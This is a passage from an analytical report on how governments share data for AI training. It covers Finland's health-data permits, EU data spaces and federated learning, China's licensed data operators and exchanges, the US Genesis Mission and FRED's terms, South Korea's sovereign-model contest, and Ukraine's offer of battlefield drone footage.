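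Findata was slow at first, with reported waits of up to 14 months, but has since become much faster. In 2024 the median decision time was 82 days and the fastest decision took 10, according to *Quantify leads with most Findata permits issued in 2024* (2025), a summary of Findata's annual review by the consultancy Quantify Research. The government information site Suomi.fi gives the official limit as three months from a complete application.

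The 82 days cover only the decision, the first row of the table above. The holders must then extract the data before anyone can use them. Findata made 340 decisions that year, including 114 new permits, 183 amendments to existing permits and 22 approved requests for statistics. If amendments are quicker to decide, new applicants typically waited longer than 82 days for a decision.

Finland's experience may not be a very good guide to how AI companies will fare under the EU regulation, which would let them apply openly to train a commercial model. Suomi.fi lists the purposes for which Findata can give access to pseudonymised data as scientific research, statistics, planning and reporting by authorities, and teaching material. These don't include product development, so a company applying to Findata would presumably have to present its work as research.

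### Are permits too slow for AI?

The best argument for permits is that, without them, most health records would realistically not be accessible. TNO reports that access for research and policy has increased significantly in Finland since the 2019 law. This suggests that permits are compatible with wide use, although it does not prove that they caused the increase. ICT&health's *Finnish success formula for secure data sharing in healthcare* concludes that trust, clear rules and a centralised approach make sharing possible, but acknowledges that waits are sometimes long.

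Permits also let the authorities see who is using the data and stop them, which neither India nor the UK can do once someone has downloaded an open file. Under the EU regulation, access bodies must publish applications, permits and refusals, so a patient group or journalist could look up which company is using which records and why.

Some of the complaints that permits are too slow come from Finland itself. Sitra, a public innovation fund, argues in *Fragmented health data and expertise must be unified* that separate data stores and rigid permitting keep the country from efficiently using the data AI needs. It wants a single national model combining infrastructure, permits and research.

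An eight-month wait is probably tolerable for a developer with a narrow, well-defined task, since pancreatic tumours, for example, will look the same next year. But people who train models often discover what they need only by trying. After a first attempt, the start-up in Lisbon might find that its model fails on scans from one type of machine, or that adding blood tests would help a lot. It would then have to apply for an amendment. This seems to be common, since Findata approved 1.6 amendments for every new permit.

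The regulation also requires applicants to show, before they see the data, that the data are necessary for a stated purpose. This works well for a study of one disease but badly for a general medical model meant to learn from everything in a patient's record. The developer of such a model cannot say in advance which details will matter, and faster decisions would not solve that problem.

Computing power may also limit AI training, since the training has to take place inside the secure environment. The University of Eastern Finland's *Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data* advises researchers to identify special needs, such as high-performance computing, because national services are still developing in stages. TEHDAS2, the EU-funded project behind the specification by Lehväslaiho and colleagues, recommends a market of specialised environments, some of which could presumably offer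 the processors that AI training requires.

Delays will probably hurt small companies most. Access bodies may put public institutions ahead of private applicants when they are short of staff. The regulation also doesn't restrict private agreements, so a large company with the money and lawyers to negotiate directly with a hospital can avoid the queue.

### The common European data spaces

In other sectors, the EU relies mainly on persuasion. Between 2021 and 2024, the Commission funded 14 data spaces with an average of €24 million each, and organisations choose whether to offer data through them.

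In the mobility data space, for example, an operator of charging stations could keep its records on its own servers and publish a description of them and the terms for using them. A developer could find the description, accept the terms and connect to the operator's system. To make such connections easier, the Commission pays for Simpl, free software components that different data spaces can share.

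Some of the data spaces are likely to be much more useful for AI than others. One of the most promising holds anonymised cancer images with expert annotations, and the European Commission expects it to contain more than 60 million images by 2027. Another will give court rulings and legislation common identifiers so that legal software can use them more easily. A defence data space is also planned. The Commission is adding about €100 million for data spaces from 2026. It says the main challenge is to scale them up, which suggests that many are still small.

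### Data labs and federated learning

A data space can help a developer find data, but the data may still be in incompatible formats, full of personal details or under the control of companies that do not trust one another. The European Commission wants "data labs" to deal with these problems. They would clean and label data, remove personal details, generate synthetic data, advise on the law and help small companies find what they need. The strategy sets out nine kinds of service but lists one twice. The Commission's *Data Union in a nutshell* lists six and does not list anonymisation or synthetic data separately.

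Taking part is voluntary, and data holders decide who may use their data and how. The Commission gives the example of a company that wants to predict when electric cars will need maintenance. It needs sensor data from several manufacturers, but the manufacturers fear exposing trade secrets and breaking competition law. A data lab could let the company train its model without the data leaving the manufacturers' systems.

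This method is called federated learning. Each manufacturer receives a copy of the model, trains it on its own cars and sends back the adjusted weights. A coordinator averages them, giving more influence to those with more data:

new weight = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here wₖ is the value of a weight after training at manufacturer k, nₖ is the number of cars in that manufacturer's data and n is the total number of cars. Suppose three manufacturers have data on 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 cars, and their training gives values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one weight. The new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44. The coordinator does the same for every other weight, sends the new model back to the manufacturers and repeats the process, often for many rounds.

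Federated learning reduces the need to move data, but it does not guarantee privacy, because the weights each participant sends back can still reveal something about its data. The Commission therefore also mentions homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data while they remain encrypted, and secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Both usually make training slower and more expensive.

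Federated learning could be particularly useful for health data. The Atlantic Council (2026), a US think tank, says moving European data outside the EU for pooled global datasets is a legal liability, and expects developers to rely more on federated or local systems. But the export rule is hard to apply to federated learning. If the start-up trained its model for 100 rounds in secure environments in five countries, 500 sets of weights would leave those environments. It is unclear whether an access body would have to check each set as a download. Lehväslaiho and colleagues propose only tentative requirements for federated computing, which they describe as an active area of research.

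### Progress by late 2026

The Commission planned to open the first data labs by the end of 2025 at its AI Factories, centres that give developers access to European supercomputers. Its web page on the strategy, last updated on 5 November 2026, still lists launching the labs as an initiative and does not name any in operation, though some may have opened without being listed there.

The same page from the European Commission gives a rough idea of progress on the strategy's other promises:

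| Action | Deadline | Status on the page in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the Digital Omnibus | End of 2025 | Done |
| Open a legal helpdesk on the Data Act, the EU's main law on using and sharing data | End of 2025 | Done |
| Launch the first data labs | End of 2025 | Listed as an initiative, with no lab named |
| Set up a forum for public broadcasters and AI developers | June 2026 | Not mentioned |
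| Start crowdsourcing data in smaller European languages | June 2026 | Not mentioned |
| Expand the list of "high-value datasets", including to legal and court data | End of 2026 | Listed as an initiative |
| Make 30 million digitised cultural objects available for AI training | End of 2026 | Listed as an initiative |

The Commission has made more progress with legal proposals and advice than with the actions that would give developers more data. The last two deadlines have not yet passed, and a missing entry on a web page is weak evidence that nothing has happened. The page also gives only general information about the measures against data leakage abroad that the strategy promised for 2026.

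In September 2026 the Commission consulted the public on draft rules for HealthData@EU, the network that will connect the health scheme's national access bodies, according to *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026), an entry on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. The Commission must adopt the final rules by 26 March 2027. The rules for secure processing environments are due the same day, and each country must name its access bodies by then.

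## Licensed operators and data exchanges in China

In China, a local government usually licenses a company to process public data, and AI developers and other customers buy the products that company makes. This arrangement, called authorised operation, gives developers less direct access than the European health scheme, under which an approved developer will analyse the records itself inside a secure environment. China combines authorised operation with state-supervised data exchanges and a national campaign to build datasets for training AI.

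### Data as a factor of production

In April 2020 China's leaders added data to their official list of factors of production (the basic inputs to an economy), alongside land, labour, capital and technology. According to *China activates data in the national interest*, by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, the leadership wants markets to allocate data but believes they cannot do so safely or efficiently without state supervision.

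The Chinese state owns urban land and leases out the right to use it. A 2022 policy known as the Data Twenty Articles took a similar approach to data. It created separate rights to hold data, to process and use them, and to manage products made from them, but did not settle who owns them. A hospital could therefore hold records while a company processes them and sells the resulting statistics. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), this means that, at least in the short run, the money will go to whoever collects or processes the data rather than to the people whose activities generated them. The processors also can't be sure their rights will last.

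The National Data Administration (NDA) runs this policy. China set up the agency in October 2023 under the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planner. CAREC Institute (2024) lists its duties as setting the basic rules for data, coordinating how organisations share and use it, and planning the digital economy. A separate agency, the Cyberspace Administration, reviews transfers of sensitive data abroad.

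### How authorised operation works

Chinese local governments also publish open data. A Fudan University laboratory counted 478,205 open datasets on 257 platforms in 2025. Authorised operation is mainly for data that a government does not want to release openly. Three national documents from January 2025 cover registering public data, licensing operators and setting prices, according to MLex's *China sets policies to regulate, boost authorized use of public data* (2025).

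Suppose a start-up wants to build a model that spots fraudulent medical insurance claims, and a city government holds millions of past claims:

1. The city registers the data, so that outsiders can learn that they exist. A national registry opened for this purpose on 1 March 2025. As Xinhua's *China's national public data platform put into service* (2025) reports, its first entries included medical insurance, weather and natural resources data.
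2. The city licenses an operator, often a state-owned company, under an agreement that sets out which data it may process and for what purposes.
3. The operator processes the claims inside a controlled system. It might remove names, link each claim to other records and mark the claims that investigators later found to be false. The raw records stay in the system.
4. The operator sells data products. These could be a table of fraud rates by type of treatment, a service that scores a new claim, or a model the operator has already trained. National rules make products free for public services and let the government limit the price of those for commercial use.

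The start-up never sees the original claims, which protects patients but limits what it can build. To fine-tune its own model, it needs many individual claims marked as honest or fraudulent, but a scoring service gives it only answers. The start-up would have to persuade the operator to prepare a training set, and it could not explore the records first to find out which details are useful. A European permit involves delays, but it lets a developer experiment with the records it covers. The Chinese arrangement is probably quicker when a suitable product already exists.

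The operator can also become a bottleneck. Local governments sometimes grant one firm exclusive rights to develop products from a body of public data, so a developer who dislikes the product or the price may have no other source. According to the Commission's staff, the central government has moved cautiously to prevent rent-seeking, in which a firm profits from controlling a public asset without adding much to it. Local rules also vary, and a developer who needs claims from ten cities may have to deal with ten operators. GDToday's *Guangzhou enters data market 2.0 with new regulations* (2025) describes that city's own data regulations, which took effect in February 2025.

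The National Data Administration has published 100 examples of how organisations have used data. In Wuhan, a system that combines public traffic data helped improve drug deliveries and warehouse management. Another platform combines geographic data for mapping services to use. Officials chose these examples, so they can't be taken as typical, and neither is evidence that anyone trained an AI model on the data.

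### What the exchanges record

A data exchange is a state-supervised marketplace where sellers list data products and buyers can compare them. China's first opened in Guiyang in 2015. Many exchanges also offer services such as cleaning data, valuing it and checking that a sale is legal.

The exchanges handle private data, such as a logistics company's delivery records, as well as products made from public data, such as a city's insurance claims. Only the public data products belong to a national data commons. On the Guiyang exchange, government agencies and state-owned enterprises accounted for most of the data sold as of 2023.

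A buyer must register, which typically requires a company and a named legal representative. *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman, 2026) explains that the exchange verifies the participants, logs each transaction and keeps an audit trail. An official could therefore find out which company bought which product, and from whom. China's Data Security Law of 2021 also obliges exchanges to give data to the police and state security services on demand. A planned national infrastructure could extend this tracing beyond the exchanges. The official plan, translated by the Georgetown University research centre CSET as *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025), covers common identifiers for data and ways to authenticate users.

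Like AIKosh, an exchange may not know which model a buyer trains on a downloaded file. The National Data Administration (NDA) is encouraging sellers to offer APIs instead of files, which would give sellers, and potentially the state, more control after the sale.

Most trades still take place outside the exchanges. The share traded through the exchanges or registered with them rose from under 5% in 2021 to around 20% in 2024, according to the Commission's staff. The share that the exchanges actually host may be lower. China Daily's *National public data platform to begin trial run* puts the whole data market at over 160 billion yuan in 2024, a fifth of which is over 32 billion. The exchanges in Guiyang, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing together traded only about 10 billion yuan in 2023. The gap could be due to growth between 2023 and 2024, trading on smaller exchanges, private deals that were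 only registered, or bad figures, since many of the published volumes conflict.

Companies have several reasons to avoid the exchanges. The large technology firms regard their data as a competitive advantage, and many became wary of state-led services after the government's 2020 crackdown on the industry. Buyers often find duplicate or poor-quality listings. The government does not seem to be relying on the exchanges alone, since the National Data Administration's *National Data Work Conference Calls for Accelerated Cultivation of Three Types* (2026) gives them a role alongside private platforms and data service firms.

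### The dataset plan of June 2026

The NDA adopted a plan for "high-quality industry datasets" on 3 June 2026 and published it five days later. By the official definition, a high-quality dataset is one that developers can use directly to train AI and that effectively improves a model's performance. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions to Accelerate the Development* (2026) summarises the plan's six actions:

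| Action | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Expand supply | Build datasets across industries, in more formats, and connect them to the national data infrastructure |
| Improve labelling | Combine human labellers, experts and software, and continue pilots in selected cities |
| Raise quality | Develop common standards and tests whose results count nationwide |
| Encourage use | Pair datasets with real applications and publicise successful ones |
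| Improve management | Track datasets from collection onwards, and develop rules on rights and ethics |
| Create value | Develop ways to sell datasets, treat them as financial assets and price them by the token |

The NDA hopes to create what it calls a "data flywheel". For example, a factory might use a model to find faulty parts, and its inspectors would correct the model's mistakes. Those corrections would become training data for a better model, which more factories would want to use.

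The NDA's goals for the end of 2028 are datasets that users have tested in real applications across key sectors, a set of model projects, leading data companies, skilled workers, and shared standards and tools. The official summary gives no numerical targets, so it would be hard to show that the plan had failed. Some provinces are more specific. Shandong, for example, aims to have 50 high-quality datasets by the end of 2027.

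The final plan closely follows the draft that the NDA opened for a week of public comment in April. The National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial* (2026), a translation of the draft, has the same six actions and 2028 goals. The draft named 18 sectors, including health care, finance and public security. The clearest change in the final plan is the addition of social credit, the government's system for recording whether companies and individuals obey the law and meet their obligations. Both versions also name five newer fields, including robotics and self-driving vehicles.

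USITO is an office that represents US technology firms in China. Its *NDA Released Implementation Plan for Advancing High-Quality Industry Datasets* describes a closer link in the final plan between data policy and the government's "AI+" programme for spreading AI through the economy, and a clearer policy on using data to train models. The draft had proposed to "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use under copyright", which could matter a great deal to developers. The official summary of the final plan mentions only data rules "tailored for AI development".

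### The national platform and the official totals

The National Dataset Management Service Platform, run by a research institute under the NDA's guidance, opened for trial use on 29 April 2026. Suppliers use it to publish datasets and have their quality assessed, users search it, and officials use it to monitor what organisations are building. The NDA calls the design "physically distributed but logically centralised", meaning the data stay with their holders while the state keeps a single catalogue. The UK's National Data Library has a similar design, but the Chinese platform certifies the organisations that use it.

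The catalogue contains a small fraction of the datasets the government says exist. The table combines figures from Hoffman, Xinhua's *National Data Administration* (2026), Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) and two Chinese news reports, 东方财富网's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超12万个* (2026) and IT之家's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超 12.6 万个，总体量超 1815PB* (2026). A petabyte is a million gigabytes.

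| Date | High-quality datasets nationwide | Total volume, petabytes | Datasets on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Over 35,000 | Over 400 | Not yet open |
| End of March 2026 | Over 116,000 | Over 960 | Not yet open |
| 31 May 2026 | No figure | No figure | 1,350 |
| End of June 2026 | About 120,000 | Over 1,565 | 1,433 |
| August 2026 | Over 126,000 | Over 1,815 | Over 1,700 |

The 1,350 datasets on the platform at the end of May were about 1.2% of the national total at the end of March. The platform was then a month old, and some of the other datasets are probably on local platforms or in use inside the companies that built them. But a dataset that a company keeps for itself doesn't help other developers, so the national total is a poor measure of what China's data commons offers.

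Epoch AI estimates that all usable public human text comes to 300 trillion tokens, which would take up only one or two petabytes. Nearly all of China's 1,815 petabytes must therefore be something else, such as video, images and sensor readings. That would fit current demand, since a June 2026 list of datasets wanted in Beijing, 北京市经济和信息化局's *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), includes first-person video of hands manipulating objects and force readings from robot grippers.

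The growth figures are odd. Between March and June, the total rose by roughly 4,000 datasets and 605 petabytes, or about 150 terabytes per new dataset, compared with an average of about 8 terabytes per dataset in March. The new datasets may have been far larger, existing ones may have grown, or officials may have changed how they count.

The totals also do not establish quality. The official definition requires a dataset to improve a model, but according to 东方财富网, NDA deputy head Yu Ying said in July that testing had covered 12 datasets. That is one in 10,000 of the national total. For the other datasets, the label presumably depends largely on what their builders report.

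None of these figures measures use. The platform had certified 578 organisations by the end of June, but this number combines suppliers with users. India's AIKosh at least publishes download counts. Better evidence for China would be the number of buyers per dataset, repeat purchases, or the names of models trained on the data.

Organisations may also build datasets for reasons unrelated to AI. Since January 2024, Chinese companies have been able to record data as an asset, initially valued at what it cost to produce. This can make a company's finances look stronger even if nobody wants the data. By December 2025, 136 listed companies had put 3.8 billion yuan of data on their balance sheets. Some borrowers also issued securities backed by data assets. In June 2026, the government stopped approving new ones, partly because many issuers were local government financing companies trying to get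 around debt limits.

### Economic policy and state control

The Chinese government argues that valuable data will stay inaccessible unless somebody has a reason to prepare and supply them. Fan (2025) reports in *China working to boost 'authorized operation of public data'* that Chen Ronghui, another NDA deputy head, described authorised operation as a "useful complement" to open data that would stimulate both supply and use. Liu Liehong, who heads the NDA, emphasises industrial data. AI models for factories need records from production lines, and robots need visual, tactile and audio data from the real world.

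This argument is fairly strong for data that are costly to prepare or that a government could not safely publish, but weaker for data it could give away. Boswarva's objection to charging in the UK applies here too, since an agency that earns money from a dataset has a reason not to release it for free.

Hoffman, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank that is generally critical of the Chinese government, thinks the plan's economic aims are real but inseparable from political control. The plan covers public security and social credit, and the official standard for a high-quality dataset includes a "correct" viewpoint. Hoffman argues that better datasets will make policing and social credit more effective because agencies will be able to combine records they now keep apart. The list of sectors and the Data Security Law are good evidence that the state wants this ability and has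 the legal power to get the data. They don't show that any dataset built under the plan has improved a policing system yet. Hoffman describes this as a long-term effect and progress on sharing social credit data as uneven.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China. Its staff wrote the August 2026 brief, which does not necessarily represent the commissioners' views. Much of the brief's evidence suggests that China has had limited success, even though it treats data as part of a national contest and urges Congress to consider a US data strategy, which could have led it to exaggerate. It reports low trading volumes, reluctant companies and a finding that 85% of the data on open government platforms was incomplete as of 2023. The Commission's staff still think China could gain an advantage in robotics and other physical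 uses of AI, because its factories generate a lot of data that can't be collected from the web.

### Access for foreign firms

China does not appear to have published a general rule that bars foreign firms from buying data products or using the national platform, and the April draft encouraged international cooperation. A foreign company with a Chinese subsidiary could probably register on an exchange, since the formal requirements are modest, but a company without one would find it much harder. Some open data platforms require a China-based account and personal details before downloading data, and the Commission's staff could not open the websites of many exchanges, possibly because China blocks access from abroad.

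Taking the data out of China is a bigger problem. Some exports of "important data" and personal information need a security assessment first. Free trade zones have begun to list the data that need an assessment, which has made reviews fewer and faster. But it remains unclear what counts as a matter of national security, and the penalties for violations have increased. A foreign carmaker might therefore buy Chinese road data and train a driving model in Shanghai, but be unable to combine the data with its records in Germany.

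Foreign firms may also face subsidised competitors. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a trade-policy database, classifies the dataset plan as state aid that is "likely harmful" to foreign commercial interests. This classification is a judgement about the type of policy, and the entry gives no start date for the aid.

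## Data for chosen partners in the United States, South Korea and Ukraine

The most selective way to share government data is to choose the developers first and then give them the data. The United States does this for scientific research, South Korea for a domestic language model and Ukraine for military AI. In each case the developers also get something else they want, such as computing power, money or a chance to test a product in combat.

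### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), puts the Department of Energy in charge of a single platform for training scientific AI. The department already runs the national laboratories and their supercomputers. A few months earlier, the administration's AI Action Plan had called AI-ready scientific datasets a "national strategic asset", as Hendrix (2025) notes in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*.

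The platform is supposed to combine data with supercomputers, ready-made scientific models, AI agents that plan experiments, and robotic laboratories that carry them out. The data consist of open scientific datasets, federally curated datasets, proprietary data from companies, and synthetic data from the department's own simulations. The order describes the federal holdings as the world's largest collection of scientific datasets but does not name any of the datasets. It leaves the choice to the Secretary of Energy, who must also plan how to bring in data from other agencies, universities and approved companies.

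The order sets a series of deadlines:

| Task for the Secretary of Energy | Days allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| List at least 20 national challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors | 60 | 23 January 2026 |
| Identify the available computing, storage and networks | 90 | 22 February 2026 |
| Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more | 120 | 24 March 2026 |
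| Review the laboratories' capacity for AI-directed experiments | 240 | 22 July 2026 |
| Try to demonstrate a working platform on at least one challenge | 270 | 21 August 2026 |
| Report to the president on use, results and partnerships | One year | 24 November 2026 |

The fifth row includes the word "try" because the order makes the demonstration subject to available funding. An executive order can't appropriate money, so the department has to pay for the mission from its existing budget or persuade Congress to increase that budget.

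### How a company gets in

Suppose a fusion start-up wants to train a model that predicts when the plasma in a reactor is about to become unstable. The national laboratories have decades of measurements from experimental reactors. To use them, the start-up would need an agreement with the department or one of its laboratories, such as a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a company and a federal laboratory share the work. The department would vet the people involved and check that the project complied with the rules on classified information, privacy and exports. It would then let the start-up use the relevant data, and perhaps a supercomputer, under a data-use agreement.

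The order calls for standard versions of these agreements and uniform rules for access, which would make the scheme much more predictable than a series of private deals. But the order doesn't give anyone a right to the data or specify whether a partner can take a copy away.

In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. These were mostly statements of intent to work together, and signing one did not in itself give a company access to any particular dataset. Many of these companies were also offering the department their models and chips, so the government is a customer and collaborator as well as a supplier of data.

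Smaller organisations have also been able to take part through competitive research grants. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) reported in July that the department had chosen nearly 300 projects from applications spanning all 50 states.

### Who owns the models

The order requires the Secretary to write clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialisation, including for inventions from experiments directed by AI. It does not itself settle who owns a model trained on the platform.

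Existing law gives some idea of the likely result. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and small businesses can generally keep the rights to inventions they make with federal money, while the government gets a free licence to use them. In a cooperative agreement, the company and the laboratory negotiate the rights to inventions, and the company can usually get at least the option of an exclusive licence in its field. The two can also keep some results confidential for up to five years.

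These rules were written with patents in mind and fit trained models awkwardly. A company would more naturally protect a model's weights as a trade secret than as an invention. If the fusion start-up kept its weights secret, other fusion companies would not get the model, even though taxpayers had paid for the measurements and perhaps the computing. They would not get the data either, unless they were also admitted. The department could avoid this by requiring partners to share their models on the platform. The order allows for "model-sharing agreements" but does not make sharing a condition of access.

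### The first year's results

The Department of Energy added 18 projects in October 2026, 12 of them in the larger "Phase II" category. This brought the first year's total to 297, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) puts the new Phase II awards at $159 million, or about $13 million each.

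The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), updated on the mission's first anniversary, also claims "billions in public-private partnerships". Grants and partnerships are evidence that the mission is active, but poor evidence of what it has done with federal data, since a team can win a grant and train its model entirely on its own measurements. As with China's dataset totals, the names of models trained on the data would be better evidence.

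Money constrains the Genesis Mission. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs it, has spent months asking Congress for more, Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Gil also wants to build an "Internet of Science" and rejects reports that the department is diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. If the reports were right, the platform would be using grant money that some scientists might otherwise have spent on collecting new data.

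### FRED and the open tradition

Choosing partners departs from usual American practice. Works that federal employees produce as part of their jobs have no copyright in the United States, and agencies have long let anyone download weather records, satellite images and census tables. The main risk for users has been that an agency stops publishing data, as happened when the government removed some federal datasets in 2025.

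FRED, a database of economic statistics, is often cited as a model of this openness. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, one of the US central bank's twelve regional banks, has run it since 1991. It offers more than 800,000 free data series from over 100 sources, and viewing them doesn't require an account. *The Fed's 35-year open data bet is a model for the AI era* (Hart, 2026) recommends FRED's approach to every agency that publishes data.

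But FRED's terms are much stricter than its reputation suggests. In June 2024 the bank told users that they could no longer use the service or its content to develop or train AI, as the St. Louis Fed's *We’ve Updated Our Terms of Use* (2024) records. The ban was still there in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Legal Notices, Information and Disclaimers* also forbid users to:

- scrape the site or download it wholesale
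- store or archive any of its content, or add it to another database
- use FRED to build something that replaces the experience of using FRED

FRED is therefore not open data in the strict sense. The bank cannot license some of the series to others because private companies own them, but the ban on AI training covers every series, including those in the public domain.

In October 2026 the bank released a connector that lets AI assistants such as Claude or ChatGPT search FRED, read the notes on a series, fetch the figures, draw a graph and create a download link. The user signs up for a free account and accepts the terms once, according to the St. Louis Fed's *FRED MCP Connector*. To answer a question about inflation, for example, the assistant finds the consumer price index and, because the index is a level rather than a rate, requests its change over the past year. The response includes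 the date of the data, since economic statistics are often revised.

FRED already had heavy automated use, and Hart says half of its "friends" are now computers. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed adapting data tools for AI bots* that Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller said the new protocol would ensure that AI agents interpret and source the data accurately. In *Connect your AI assistant to FRED* (2026), the St. Louis Fed similarly explains that people now look for answers through AI and that it wants those answers to come from its data.

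Allowing lookup but not training is sensible for economic statistics, which change often. But the September terms fit the connector badly. Read literally, the ban on storing any content would stop a chatbot from saving a conversation that contains an unemployment rate, even though the connector offers files to download. The ban on using FRED "in connection with" AI development could also stop a company from using the connector to test its own assistant.

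The bank can end anyone's access to the programming interface at any time and for any reason. A user whose licence ends must destroy all copies of FRED's content. These terms give the bank far more formal control than India or the UK has over an openly licensed file. But the bank would struggle to discover that a developer had kept a copy, and the developer could get many of the same figures from the agencies that produce them, such as the unemployment rate from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

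The Energy Department vets everyone who uses its platform but wants them to train models there, while the St. Louis Fed lets in almost anyone but forbids model training.

### South Korea's competition

In August 2025, South Korea's science ministry chose five of fifteen applicant teams to build a "sovereign" foundation model, meaning one that Korean organisations develop and control. Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage led the chosen teams. The ministry wanted them to reach at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models, and planned to eliminate teams about every six months until two remained.

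The main prize was computing power, but the teams also received data. The ministry's plan provided about 10 billion won (roughly $7 million) for data that the teams would choose and share, and about 2.8 billion won for each team to build and process its own data. Joint purchasing makes sense when several developers want the same archive of Korean books or news, because one negotiation replaces five and a start-up gets the same material as a conglomerate. This approach also means the government is mostly paying for private data rather than opening its own.

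South Korea also has a separate catalogue, AI Hub, for users who are not chosen partners. It is a national data commons in the ordinary sense, run by a government agency, and offers hundreds of datasets for training AI, including Korean speech, text and images. Users must register before downloading, and most of the datasets are reserved for Korean nationals, a restriction that India's AIKosh does not appear to have.

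The first elimination came in January 2026. The ministry gave 40 points for benchmark results, 35 for outside experts' judgement and 25 for users' views. LG came first in all three. The ministry eliminated NC AI on its score. Naver scored well enough to continue, but the ministry disqualified it because the component of its model that processes images used weights from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba. The rules required teams to train their models from scratch.

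Naver's disqualification is the clearest case so far of a government using such a scheme to influence how developers build a model. Many companies save time and money by building on open Chinese or American weights, and the competition gave five of Korea's most capable developers a strong reason not to. The data was only a small part of that reason, because the teams were also competing for processors and official backing.

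The ministry had expected to drop one team but lost two, so it reopened the competition for one place. Naver and NC AI declined to try again, and in February 2026 the ministry chose Motif Technologies, a start-up. That made four teams, with the next evaluation due in August.

The winners also have to release their models openly, as they promised, and LG, SK Telecom and Upstage had all published weights by early 2026. A Korean company that never entered can therefore build on the models, although it cannot get the data behind them. This gives outsiders more than the Genesis order guarantees.

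### Ukraine's battlefield data

By late 2024 one Ukrainian system, OCHI, had gathered about two million hours of drone footage from more than 15,000 crews. Such footage is valuable for military AI because it is hard to imitate. A model trained on clean photographs of tanks may fail to recognise one that is burnt, under netting or half hidden by trees when the video comes from a cheap camera through radio interference.

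Ukraine's government has opened this material in stages. In January 2026 its defence technology agency, Brave1, launched the Dataroom, a secure environment built with the US software company Palantir. The Dataroom began with visual and thermal images of aerial targets, including the Shahed attack drones that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities. Developers can use it to train and test software that detects and intercepts such targets.

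In March, Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced that allies and their companies would also be able to train models on Ukrainian data. He described millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights. The annotations matter at least as much as the images, because without them a developer would have to pay people who can tell damaged vehicles apart to label the images.

Ukraine says partners will train their models through a platform without direct access to its sensitive databases. The EU plans a similar secure environment for health records, but the danger for Ukraine is that footage would reveal where its crews fly, what their cameras can see and which targets they miss.

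Trained models can also be captured, because a drone may crash behind enemy lines with the weights of its targeting software on board. Russian engineers who recovered them could look for ways to fool the model, such as camouflage it fails to recognise. Checking the model before it leaves the platform would not prevent this, so Ukraine also depends on how well its partners protect the finished product.

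Ukraine wants better weapons quickly, and Fedorov presented the offer as an exchange of data from a real war for faster development of autonomous systems. In 2025 he had called the data one of Ukraine's "cards" in its dealings with allies, which suggests that Ukraine expects political as well as technical benefits. The public statements do not set a price or a standard share of the resulting technology, and the terms may well differ by partner.

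Outsiders cannot easily tell what developers have built. Ukraine's defence ministry has its own system, Avengers, which finds military vehicles in drone and camera footage, and officials have credited it with spotting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. Avengers shows that this kind of footage can support a useful model. However, the ministry built it before the offer to allies, using data it already controlled, so it provides little evidence of what foreign companies will achieve through a restricted platform.

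The European Commission cites Ukraine's experience in its plans for a European Defence Data Space, which would probably work quite differently from Ukraine's system. Ukraine has one defence ministry, which can order its units to hand over footage and decide who sees it. The European space would have to connect many armed forces and manufacturers, each with its own secrets and rules on classified information. It would also lack Ukraine's steady supply of new combat data, unless Ukraine took part.

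### Selection, obligations and exit

| | Genesis Mission | South Korean competition | Ukraine's battlefield data |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the government chooses | Agreements with companies, and open calls for research grants | Open contest with published scoring, then repeated elimination | Approval of companies and allied governments |
| What partners must do | Pass vetting and follow security, privacy and export rules | Train from scratch, meet performance goals and release models | Train on the platform and help Ukraine develop weapons |
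| Who keeps the model | Depends on the agreement | The team, which also publishes it | Depends on the agreement |
| What a partner loses on leaving | Access to the platform, on terms set by its agreement | Public computing and data support | Access to new footage |

South Korea has the most transparent selection, because losing teams can see the criteria and their scores. It is also the harshest, because even a team that does well can be eliminated. The American scheme admits far more participants, and one company can succeed without another losing out. Ukraine probably has to keep some of its criteria secret, because publishing them would help Russia get a front company approved.

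Leaving would hurt some partners more than others. Naver could carry on after its disqualification because it had its own data, processors and customers. A drone company that lost access to Ukrainian footage would keep its existing model, but the model would work less well as Russia changed its equipment and tactics. A fusion start-up might fall somewhere in between, because its old measurements would stay valid but it may not be able to afford a supercomputer.

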